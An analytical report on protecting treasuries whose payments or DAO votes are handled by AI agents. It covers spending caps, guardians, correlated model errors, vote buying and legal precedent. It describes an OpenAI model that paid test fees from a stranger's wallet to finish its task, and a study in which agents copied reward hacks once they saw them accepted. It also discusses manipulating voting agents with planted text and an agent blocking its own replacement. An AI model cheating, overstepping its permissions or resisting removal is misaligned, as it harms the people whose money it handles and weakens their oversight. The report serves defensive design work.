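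The agent should therefore not use the same level of suspicion for every payment. If *L* is the loss from letting a theft through and *D* is the cost of delaying an honest payment, a stop is worthwhile when:

*Probability of theft > D ÷ (D + L)*

Suppose a day's delay to the software team's $50,000 grant would cause $100 worth of inconvenience. The agent should hold the payment if the chance of theft is above 0.2%. If the $50,000 were instead collateral for a loan, and a day's delay would cost $200,000 in a forced sale, the agent should hold it only if the chance of theft is above 80%. An agent can't estimate such probabilities precisely, but these thresholds are far enough apart to justify separate rules. When collateral is going to a destination that people have approved in advance, it is safer to let the agent raise an alarm but not stop the payment.

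False stops on ordinary payments may be affordable. At the 7% false-alarm rate from Cai and colleagues' tests, an agent guarding 200 payments a month would wrongly hold about 14. If each false stop costs $100, the total is $1,400 a month, and preventing one $50,000 theft every three years would roughly cover it. This calculation leaves out the cost of having people examine the 14 payments and assumes the agent would catch the theft.

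Three rules would make false stops less disruptive. The agent should place a temporary hold instead of cancelling the payment, so that nobody has to restart an approval after a mistake. It should name the recipient, amount or permission that caused the hold, so that a person can check it. It should be able to hold each payment only once unless the payload changes, since otherwise it could block a payment forever by renewing the hold.

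People must be able to overrule an agent that stops a payment, but the voters who approved the payment should not have that power. An attacker who captured the vote could use the same tokens to lift the hold. The agent that proposed the payment shouldn't be able to lift the hold either. A multisig can decide whether to lift it if the signers read the payload themselves. For urgent payments, the signers also need an agreed time limit for answering.

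The organisation also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. OpenZeppelin (2024) describes a rule at the blockchain ZKsync under which a proposal that had passed expired after 30 days if the guardians hadn't approved it, even if the security council had. The developers changed the rule so that the council's approval was enough. This makes sense when guardians who don't respond are probably absent rather than opposed. Payments held by an AI guardian can follow the same rule as unreviewed payments in a timelock, so that large payments and payments to new payees lapse unless a person confirms them.

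An agent must not be able to block its own replacement. If it can stop every proposal, it can stop one that removes it or changes its instructions, and someone who manipulated the agent could use that power to keep it in place. The signers should be able to revoke its key without its consent, and the key should expire after a few months even if they don't revoke it. Compound's lapse in 2025 shows that an expiry date is risky, so the signers should renew the key well before it expires.

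## Letting AI agents vote

A guardian has to step in only when voters have let a theft through, which has often happened because too few of them voted. BonkDAO's attacker won with about 1% of all tokens, so members holding slightly more than that could have defeated the proposal. Nobody voted against the Synthetify attacker's proposal. An AI agent could read every proposal and vote on it for its owner, even at times like the Sunday afternoon when Compound lost its vote.

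In the invented DAO, this would make a takeover much more expensive. Suppose the holders of 400,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens use agents that vote against thefts. A buyer would then need more than 400,000 votes instead of 60,000, which would cost over $4 million. If the token fell 30% afterwards, the buyer would lose about $1.2 million, compared with $180,000 before. That is less than the $5 million treasury, so the theft would still be profitable if the buyer could get enough tokens. But they would have to find two-thirds of the remaining tokens for sale, which is probably impossible.

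In February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued that limited human attention is the main problem for DAOs, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. Members may face thousands of proposals on subjects they know little about, and they lose their ongoing influence if they delegate their votes. Buterin proposed giving each person a "personal governance agent", a private language model trained on that person's writing.

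Five months earlier, Buterin had objected to a different arrangement, in which an AI decides who gets funding. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* quotes his prediction that people would plant text to override the AI's instructions "in as many places as they can". He preferred an open market of competing models, with spot checks that anyone could trigger and a human jury to judge them. The two positions are compatible, because an attacker who manipulates a single AI controls the whole decision but would have to manipulate many personal agents to do the same. However, personal agents are safer only if the same text doesn't fool most of them.

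It is also unclear how much work agents would save. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider expects that AI will mostly shift people's effort from governing to managing the bots.

### Agents that vote, or were meant to

DeGov, which makes voting software for DAOs, offers an AI delegate. DeGov's *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, a pitch to the IOTA network's community, describes an agent that analyses data on and off the blockchain and votes automatically before the deadline. Each vote comes with a comment and a link to fuller reasoning, according to DeGov's *Agent Voting*. Before voting, the agent announces the proposal on X and uses signals it gathers there. These signals may show it what members think, but they could also let people who hold no tokens influence its vote.

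Olas makes autonomous agents, including the Governatooorr, which votes on proposals according to its users' preferences. QuickNode's *Agent #7162* (2026), an entry in a public registry of agents, lists reputation scores of 100, but the registry labels them low-confidence because they are based on feedback from one client.

For the blockchain network NEAR, NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* scheduled a dashboard that evaluates proposals for late 2025, an AI delegate that votes based on those evaluations for early 2026, and an agent that adds and removes committee members after that. The dashboard reached an early release. One commenter replied to the roadmap that it was too early to trust an agent with much voting power and suggested a limit.

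That advice was sound, because the first evaluation criteria were clarity, completeness, use of the right template and fit with NEAR's mission. A well-written proposal to steal funds could meet all of them. Applicants could also screen drafts against the same criteria before publishing, which helps honest applicants but would let a dishonest one revise a proposal until it passed. The membership agent would need even tighter limits than the delegate, since whoever controls it can choose the people who make later decisions.

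NEAR's governing body, House of Stake, published a plan for April to December 2026 that doesn't mention AI delegates but does report how members had used human ones. Of 425 addresses that locked tokens to vote, 139 delegated their votes, and 56 chose a delegate that House of Stake had endorsed. Some delegates had gained substantial voting power but rarely voted. House of Stake paused the endorsed role. From these small numbers, it seems that people who lock tokens want to decide for themselves, and that a personal agent would suit them better than a shared one.

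### Agreeing with past votes is not resisting attacks

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose an option on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs. The model's choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. *Toward Web 4.0*, a May 2026 survey, calls the study the most systematic evaluation to date.

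Most of those results were easy to match, since the winning option had at least 98% of the votes in three-quarters of the proposals. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had 60% or less, the model's vote matched the result only 54.2% of the time. The model's lead over humans also depends on the counting method. The paper's breakdown by type of proposal implies that human votes matched the result about 88% of the time, which would cut the lead from 16 points to about four.

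The experiment provides very little evidence about attacks. Capponi and colleagues report no hostile proposals in their data and leave adversarial tests to future work. The model's input included titles, descriptions, forum posts, past votes and market data, but not payloads, so it could not detect code that did something other than what the proposal described.

Agreement with the final result would be the wrong measure even if the data had included thefts, because a successful theft is a proposal that passed. An agent that voted against the BonkDAO theft would have been marked wrong. A high score also would not rule out a disaster, since an agent that approved one theft among 3,383 proposals and voted correctly on all the others would still be right 99.97% of the time.

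*QOC DAO* (2025) shows how the measure can penalise caution. It tested three OpenAI models on 102 past votes of one organisation, PowerDAO. The better models rejected more of the proposals that the DAO had accepted, and accepted fewer of those it had rejected. Nobody knows whether the extra rejections were mistakes, because members may have been wrong to accept some of those proposals.

A DAO that wants to test an agent voter should therefore mix known thefts with honest proposals that resemble them, and count approved thefts separately from rejected honest proposals. Tests by Cai and colleagues showed that a model can do well on one measure only because it does badly on the other.

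### Ten agents, one mistake

Suppose ten agents each vote wrongly on 10% of proposals. If their errors are independent, six or more will be wrong together about once in 6,800 proposals, and all ten about once in 10 billion. If they are copies of one model and are wrong on the same proposals, all ten will be wrong on one proposal in ten.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, measured by how much its vote share varies:

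*Effective voters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × γ)*

Here *n* is the number of voters and *γ* is the correlation between them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

| Correlation | 10 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a weak correlation between voters makes most of a large crowd redundant. But *Odds Law* shows that a large enough majority vote still reaches the right answer if the shared influence only adds noise. The majority fails when the shared influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right, which is what text written to deceive a particular model is meant to do.

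Measured correlations between language models' votes are high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models used as judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that of nine independent judges would have been, and more sophisticated ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.39. With the same correlation, Cybergov's three models would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an even higher correlation for trading signals. Three signals from language models were equivalent to 1.03 independent signals, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single signal.

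None of these tests involved DAO proposals, for which correlations could be lower. They could also be higher, because an attacker might write a proposal to fool every agent at once, and ordinary test questions aren't written to do that.

If 400,000 votes in the invented DAO depend on one model, and one deceptive text in ten fools it, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting all those votes without paying for them. The attacker needs $100,000 of tokens to submit the proposal but can sell them afterwards. Buying the votes would cost $1.2 million, while each attempt to deceive the model would cost little and offer a one-in-ten chance at $5 million.

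Disagreement among agents may be more useful than a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Nobody can tell in advance which model to believe, but a treasury can hold a payment for a person to examine whenever any agent objects.

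This would produce more false alarms, so the right number of objections depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates this from the votes of 28 models on four tasks. Adding more agents doesn't eliminate shared errors, and these errors can change which threshold minimizes losses. A DAO that assumes its agents are independent may therefore choose the wrong threshold.

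### When agents can see what others approved

The errors discussed so far come from models that judge the same text alike. Agents can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only code written to cheat could pass, and instructed them not to cheat. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

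A voting agent that looks up similar past proposals sees the same kind of signal, because those that passed are marked as accepted. The Tornado Cash attacker relied on human voters to infer that a proposal resembling an accepted one was also acceptable. But the 94% figure doesn't transfer to voting. Vaid tested only programming tasks, where agents had to cheat to pass and the record showed them how. A voter gains nothing by approving a theft. About four-fifths of the 20,111 agents also ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

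Other people's votes may move an agent less, though the evidence is weak. In *DAO-AI*, the model chose once from the proposal alone and once with the discussion and the votes so far. Its choice changed on only 4% of proposals. But the study used a different model, and nobody was trying to mislead it.

For a treasury, Vaid's results on warnings matter more than the headline figure. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test before anyone had accepted the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after a cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still copied it. If voting agents behave similarly, a warning has to reach them before they see any approval, and it could be unwise to keep a list of past thefts in their records, even marked "rejected". Vaid didn't test whether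 deleting the cheats would work better.

### Who ends up holding the votes

AI agents would be joining a system in which a few wallets already hold most of the voting power. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* found that the ten largest token holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of 48 DAOs. Delegation often concentrates power further. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' share of the voting power was at least five percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. In about 40% of the DAOs with delegation, the gap was negligible.

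The study's figures on staking are a better guide to what agents might do. Where votes depend on locked tokens, members may have to lock theirs for up to four years, and keep renewing the lock, to get full voting power. Members who wanted the income without this work turned to services that manage the locks for them and keep the votes. Convex now controls 53% of the voting power at Curve, a large exchange, and Aura controls 65% at Balancer. A popular voting-agent service could collect votes in the same way, even if it described each agent as personal, because whoever hosts the agents can change all their instructions.

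The 0x Protocol already offers a partial remedy by letting a wallet split its votes among several delegates. It was the only DAO in the study where delegated power was less concentrated than direct power. A holder could divide votes between agents from different operators, so that an intruder at one operator would control only some of the votes. However, the same deceptive text might still fool both agents.

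AI agents could make vote buying easier. A member with 100 of the invented DAO's tokens would lose $500 if a theft emptied the treasury, but 100 votes almost never decide the result. An agent told only to maximise its owner's income might therefore sell the vote for $5. Few members would look for a buyer to earn that, but an agent could do it with almost no effort. Austgen and colleagues argue that delegation can in theory spread power by putting idle tokens to use, but they have also described hidden markets for votes, in which software enforces the deal without revealing who took part. A DAO might not notice that votes were being sold this way.

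An agent's key should let it vote but not lend tokens or delegate votes, and its instructions should forbid accepting payment for votes. These restrictions don't stop an owner who wants to sell votes, so treasuries still need a cap on how much money one vote can move.

### Choosing the settings

The first choice is whether the agent advises or votes. Advice leaves the decision with a person, but at 5% turnout most people won't act on it. A middle course is to let agents vote only against proposals, as the program at ENS did. The agents then supply the opposition that absent members failed to provide. An attacker whose text fools every agent gains no votes from them and still has to buy votes. Someone could still manipulate the agents into rejecting an honest proposal, as they could with an AI guardian. Members would therefore need a way to pass an urgent repair despite the agents. For a large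 treasury, letting agents vote only against proposals seems the best place to start. Votes in favour could come later, for small payments to known recipients.

Owners need a chance to overrule their agents before the agents vote, since votes on the blockchain cannot be taken back. In a seven-day vote, the agent could tell its owner on day 3 how it intends to vote and cast the vote on day 6. If the owner doesn't reply, the agent can still vote against a proposal, but it should not vote for a large payment, because that would treat silence as approval. Owners must also be able to withdraw their voting power from the agent without the operator's help. The DAO should limit how many votes in favour can come from agents that share an operator or a model.

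**Which models to use** depends partly on how often they make the same mistakes, which an organisation can measure. If two models each miss 10 of 50 test proposals that contain a theft, and their errors are independent, they would miss about two of the same ones. If they miss nine in common, the second model catches only one theft that the first missed, and a fixed program that decodes payloads would make a better second check. A DAO can't choose the model for every member's personal agent, but it can ask operators to disclose their models, and it can publish the share of votes that depends on each.

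Like any AI reader, a voting agent should read the payload before the description. It shouldn't see the running total or other agents' votes. It also shouldn't see public replies or social media posts, since anyone can write them. An agent cut off from discussion will miss honest objections. In *DAO-AI*, seeing the discussion and the votes raised agreement with the final result by less than one percentage point, so the agent seems to lose little on ordinary proposals.

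Publishing an agent's reasons lets owners see when it has misread a proposal. But if agents publish their reasons for approval during the vote, other agents could copy them, and an attacker can see which arguments worked. Agents can hold these reasons until voting closes, but they should send warnings to people and other agents at once, for example when they find that a payload pays an unknown wallet.

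Whatever the agents recommend, humans need to vote on any payment too large for the organisation to lose, and on changes that a paying agent's key shouldn't allow, such as creating tokens or changing who controls a program. Humans should also decide close votes, because the model in *DAO-AI* matched barely half of the contested results.

If agents are allowed to vote in favour of payments, a person should confirm any payment that would have failed without the agents' votes. The software team's $50,000 grant had 43,000 votes towards a quorum of 40,000. If an agent had cast 10,000 of those, the human votes would have fallen 7,000 short, and the payment should wait until a person has read the proposal. If most proposals need this confirmation, too few people are voting, and the DAO should reduce the amount that can be approved in a single vote.

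## What carries over to treasuries outside blockchains

Most organisations that let an AI agent make payments will use a bank account, and no outsider will vote on the payments. How much they can learn from thefts from DAOs depends on which features of a blockchain made those thefts possible.

Attackers of DAOs could buy votes anonymously on an open market. A company doesn't sell votes on its supplier payments, so it doesn't need a quorum measured in tokens. It still has to compare how much money an approval can release with what it would cost an attacker to get that approval by stealing a password, bribing a clerk or planting an instruction.

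Attackers could read a DAO's rules and balance, whereas outsiders have to guess a company's private limits, although staff and suppliers may know them. But privacy also excludes people who might help. Outside analysts used public records to work out how the attacker had removed Term Finance's timelock, and strangers helped to outvote the first attempted attack on Indexed Finance. Nobody outside a company can see what its agent pays, so someone inside must be responsible for checking.

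A DAO's payments were almost impossible to reverse because of the means of payment, not the type of organisation. A manufacturer that gives its agent a wallet of dollar-pegged tokens has the same problem.

Like a DAO, any treasury that lets an AI agent make payments relies on software that carries out any instruction in the right form. A bank's systems check the login, the balance and the payment details, but they can't check whether the directors want the payment. An agent with access to the account can send a valid order after reading an invoice correctly, misreading it or following instructions planted by a stranger.

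### Knight Capital: a limit that stopped nothing

Valid orders can cause large losses without an attacker or an AI. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, found when it investigated.

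Knight's order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that switched it on. That function was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares without retesting the function. The server kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

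Knight did have a $2 million limit on positions in the account that collected these trades. If the positions built up at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in under a second. But the limit wasn't linked to the router, so exceeding it didn't stop the trading. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, displayed no limits and raised no alarms. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Another part of the firm already had automatic shutdowns for some of its trading strategies.

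An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the error between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. When staff did respond to the error, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the faulty function there too. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. An organisation whose agent can make payments should write that procedure in advance, and the first step should be to cut off the agent's access to the money, before anyone looks for the cause.

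Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers and dealers with market access. The rule requires automated controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm past a preset total or appears to be an error or a duplicate. Firms must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first enforcement action under the rule.

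Knight had earlier concluded that it complied. Its staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router failed. An organisation could make the same mistake with an AI agent if it checked that a cap, a payee list and a timelock each worked but didn't ask what could get past all three.

The Knight Capital case strongly supports spending caps that block a payment before it leaves, and comparing a system's outputs with its inputs. For an agent that pays suppliers, a fixed program could match every payment to one approved invoice and stop the agent when a second payment appears for the same invoice. The case provides no evidence about manipulation, though, because a thief would try to stay below the cap and Knight's faulty server did not.

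The rule doesn't apply to a manufacturer whose agent pays invoices, but the manufacturer could copy it. The certification may be the most useful part, because it makes a named person responsible for finding out whether the controls work. The certification needs careful wording. Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, and the SEC pointed out that this did not certify that the controls complied.

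### Perry and Mylan: votes without the risk

Companies hold votes too, and investors can separate those votes from the risk of owning shares. In 2004 the drug company Mylan Laboratories planned to buy a rival, King Pharmaceuticals, and needed its own shareholders' approval. According to Hunton's *Corporate Law Update*, the deal offered King's shareholders a 61% premium, and the hedge fund Perry Corp. owned a significant stake in King. The SEC (2009) found that Perry bought nearly 10% of Mylan in order to vote for the deal.

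Perry held shares in both Mylan and King, the company Mylan planned to buy. It used swaps, contracts that passed the risk of a fall in Mylan's share price to somebody else (Haas, 2009, *SEC Resolves Empty Voting Action Involving King-Mylan Merger*). Perry could therefore vote for Mylan to pay a high price for King and profit from its King shares without losing money on its Mylan shares. The merger eventually failed.

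In the formula for the net cost of buying votes, a voter in Perry's position pays only fees and financing, because someone else bears any fall in price. A defender shouldn't count on an expected price fall as protection unless it knows the voter will bear the loss.

According to Davis Polk's *SEC Charges Perry Capital with Disclosure Violations*, the SEC criticised Perry's strategy as vote buying but penalised it, with a $150,000 fine, only for disclosing its shares too late. At the time, an investor who wanted to influence a company had ten days to report a stake above 5%. Since 2024 the deadline has been five business days.

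Such a rule would not have protected BonkDAO, where about 1% of the tokens was enough. Companies are safer mainly because a shareholder vote rarely moves money directly. Shareholders vote on a few matters, such as mergers and the election of directors. The directors control the company's payments and owe it legal duties. A company would lose some of that protection if it connected its approval system to an agent that pays as soon as it counts enough approvals.

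Perry's case shows that voting power can be separated from financial risk in an ordinary company. It is weaker evidence about what the law forbids, because Perry settled and the charge concerned disclosure.

### Payments that a bank can hold

A bank can delay a suspicious payment, a safeguard that a DAO has to build for itself. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed UK banks and other payment firms to hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. Normally they must complete a payment by the end of the next business day. To do this, a bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must need the extra time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and is liable for any resulting interest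 or charges. The power covers sterling payments within the UK.

The bank's hold works like a timelock that starts only when something looks wrong, so ordinary payments don't have to wait. The bank also makes the decision outside the company's systems, so manipulating the agent doesn't give an attacker control of the bank's fraud checks. The bank may also know things about the receiving account that the company doesn't.

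There is little evidence yet about how much the holds help. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted £257.5 million in losses from payments that fraudsters tricked people into making in the first half of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier. The total includes payments no bank found suspicious, and losses might have risen further without the holds, so the increase doesn't show that they failed. Their effect is also hard to isolate because UK payment firms had to start reimbursing many victims of this fraud, usually up to £85,000, on 7 October 2024, about three weeks before the new power began. That scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so a company with a $10 million treasury probably can't rely on it.

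A bank may not find an agent's bad payment suspicious. The order comes from the company's own system with the correct credentials, and a $24,000 invoice from a new supplier is ordinary. The company can make unusual payments stand out to the bank by giving the agent its own account with a small balance and a short list of payees.

The company also has to decide who answers when the bank questions a payment. If the agent reads the company's email and handles routine questions, it may confirm the payment itself. The bank's messages should go to a person, through a channel the agent can't use.

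Before many transfers, UK banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account, which is a simple version of checking a payload against its description. A mismatch should block the agent's payment until a person has looked at it. If the agent only receives the warning as more text to read, a plausible note about a supplier's recent change of name could persuade it to continue.

### Getting the money back

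Recovering the ether stolen from The DAO depended on a delay that nobody had designed to guard against theft. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the fund's code to move about 3.6 million ether into an offshoot of the fund. The fund's rules kept the ether there for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do.

On 20 July most of the network adopted a new version of Ethereum's software, which moved the ether to a program that let investors withdraw it. A minority refused and continued the old blockchain as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Around 14% of all ether was in the fund, so a large part of the network had reason to want the money returned.

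Few victims can expect a whole network to change its records for them, though it does happen. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* mentions that Gnosis Chain changed its blockchain to recover $9 million lost in a hack of Balancer. BonkDAO had no publicly recorded recovery five months after its theft.

Mango Markets, a trading and lending service on Solana, recovered much of its money by negotiating with the man who took it. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of its token, MNGO, then borrowed about $110 million from other users against the inflated position. He and Mango's members negotiated through its voting system. After a first proposal failed, the members approved a deal that had him return about $67 million and keep the rest, and they promised not to pursue a criminal investigation. A DAO can vote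 to give up its own claims, but the vote doesn't bind prosecutors, and US authorities arrested Eisenberg that December.

A company that pays by bank transfer has a better chance than a DAO of recovering stolen money if it acts quickly. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers. For 2023 it reported 3,008 such cases involving $758 million, of which banks froze $538 million, or 71%. These figures cover only the cases the team took on, which probably leaves out many where the money was already gone, and a frozen transfer isn't yet a refund. Even so, few DAOs have done nearly as well without the thief's cooperation.

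These ways of recovering money help much less with mistakes than with fraud. Knight traded on regulated markets with identifiable firms and still lost more than $460 million, because the people on the other side of its trades had done nothing wrong. An agent can ask an honest supplier to return an overpayment, but it usually can't ask for its money back after buying the wrong asset at the market price.

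### Is a vote won under the rules theft?

Attackers who win a vote can argue that they took nothing without permission, because the members agreed to let a program decide, the program's rules were public, and they paid the market price for every vote. They can also argue that members who wanted other limits could have written them into the code. People in the industry call this view "code is law".

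Eisenberg made a similar argument about a trade, calling it a legal trading strategy. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in 2024, but the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions in 2025. On the wire fraud charge, the judge found that Eisenberg had told Mango nothing untrue, since its software valued his collateral automatically. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that pressing a button marked "borrow" created a duty to repay.

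Prosecutors appealed. In a brief filed in December 2025, according to DL News, they argue that "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. They also argue that the program was not a special case, because people controlled it and could change or pause it, and they compare it to the software banks use to approve loans. As of early December 2026, no decision on the appeal appeared to have been published.

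Even if the ruling stands, it supports "code is law" less than it seems to. *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal* (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, 2025) points out that the court overturned the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to hold the trial. That reason doesn't settle whether the conduct was lawful. *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (WilmerHale, 2025) says that a platform's functions can help define what its users may expect of one another. But the court didn't treat those functions as relevant to Eisenberg's trading on other platforms. It judged that trading by its effect on the wider market.

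A more recent case had the opposite outcome. *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million In Hacks*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, announced computer fraud and money laundering charges over the draining of Uranium Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The defendant maintained that he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. A jury convicted him in October 2026 after about two hours, as Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that ordinary people aren't easily persuaded by this defence.

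Neither case was about a captured vote. The Mango ruling depended on the lack of a false statement, so it might not help BonkDAO's attacker, whose proposal promised reform while its payload emptied the treasury. The ruling would be more help to the proposer in a dispute like Compound's, where the third proposal openly asked for the money and people disagreed over the terms. The reply to "code is law" is therefore strongest when voters were deceived. If a buyer openly wins a vote on a bad deal, a DAO would do better to rely on a veto than on a court.

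For a company with an AI agent, the law on deception may be more helpful than it was in Mango's case. An instruction planted for an agent to read usually contains a false claim, such as a forged approval, whereas Mango's software read prices. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements made to a machine. The company can also set written terms, which Mango lacked. These could state which people can approve large payments and require suppliers to return anything the agent pays by mistake. The company should also keep a record of everything the agent read before each payment, or it may be unable to prove that anyone lied.

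### Who answers for the agent's payment

An AI agent has no money of its own and can't be sued, so someone else bears its losses. If the thief has disappeared, the organisation that gave the agent access will usually bear them.

Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers business transfers in the US, a company and its bank can agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, an order that passes generally counts as the customer's, even if the customer didn't authorise it. The exception is when the customer can prove that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its own systems. A company that connected an AI agent to its account would probably struggle to prove this and have to bear the loss, as a DAO does when a harmful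 order is valid under its rules.

A company can't easily blame its agent when a customer or supplier loses money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$800 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim was small and concerned advice, not payments, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that a company had authorised to spend money.

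The model's developer or the company that sells the agent could share the loss, but software contracts usually limit what a vendor has to pay. Before deploying the agent, the organisation should check whether its vendor contract and crime insurance cover payments caused by prompt injection. Some policies distinguish between a thief who breaks into a system and an employee who is tricked into paying, and a manipulated agent doesn't clearly fit either category. If neither the vendor nor the insurer will cover the loss, the agent should not be able to lose more than the organisation can afford.

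One person in the organisation should be responsible for the agent's limits, much as Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls. Otherwise the finance team may assume that the engineers set the limits, while the engineers assume that finance asked for them.

### What firms now ask of agents that pay

Payment companies have started to build standards around proof of what a person authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. A buyer who is present signs a mandate for the exact purchase and price. If the buyer is away, the agent works from a mandate they signed earlier, which sets conditions such as what to buy and how much to spend.

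A signature on the exact purchase works much like the fingerprint that ties a DAO's approval to the code that will run. If someone changes the price or the seller afterwards, the signature no longer matches. A mandate that only sets conditions protects less, because a manipulated agent can make a bad purchase that satisfies every condition. The record would then help settle who authorised what, but it wouldn't have prevented the loss. The standard therefore protects a treasury more when the conditions are narrower.

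The permission rules in *AESP* and AWS's split between setting a budget and spending it would also make sense for a company's bank account. The agent's login to that account shouldn't be able to add payees or raise its own limit.

Microsoft's September 2026 draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct covers the model's own behaviour. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The OpenAI model that paid test fees from a stranger's wallet worked around the rules to finish its task. Under a code like Microsoft's, it should have reported that it had no funds and stopped.

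Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and it planned a revision to guide development from 2027, so there are no results to judge. A model that follows the code could still pay a thief if it mistakes a planted instruction for its owner's wishes. The code therefore can't replace a spending cap, but it could reduce the risk that an agent bypasses the cap to finish its work.

### Which safeguards transfer

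The table below compares each safeguard with the nearest equivalent for an organisation that pays through a bank.

| Safeguard | What it relied on in a DAO | Counterpart in an ordinary organisation | Does the evidence transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum priced against the treasury | Votes with a market price | More approvers for larger payments | Only the principle. Nobody can look up the price of deceiving an approver |
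| Snapshot or locked tokens | A public record of holdings | A fixed date for counting shareholders' votes, and disclosure of large stakes | Partly. Perry shows that voters can shed the financial risk |
| Check of the payload | Published code and simulation | Matching payee, account and amount to an approved invoice | Yes for exact comparisons. AI readers' error rates need fresh tests on invoices |
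| Spending cap | A program that blocks payments above the limit | A limit at the bank or payment service that the agent can't change | Yes. Knight shows the cost of a limit that blocks nothing |
| Separate powers | Different keys for different actions | Separate logins for adding payees, setting limits and paying | Yes, because a valid order from one login is enough in both settings |
| Timelock | A queue that payments can't bypass, and people watching it | Scheduled payments, plus the bank's power to hold suspicious ones | Partly. The need for someone to respond transfers, but results for bank holds are unclear |
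| Guardian | A key that can cancel but not pay | A finance officer who can stop payments, backed by the bank's fraud team | Partly. The DAO evidence comes from about ten attacks |
| AI agents that vote only against proposals | Token holders who rarely vote | An AI reviewer that can send a payment to a person | Weakly. Shared mistakes are likely, but nobody has measured them on company payments |
| Reversal after payment | A network's consent or the thief's cooperation | Bank recalls, insurance and the courts | No. Banks have their own record, which is better when the victim reports quickly |
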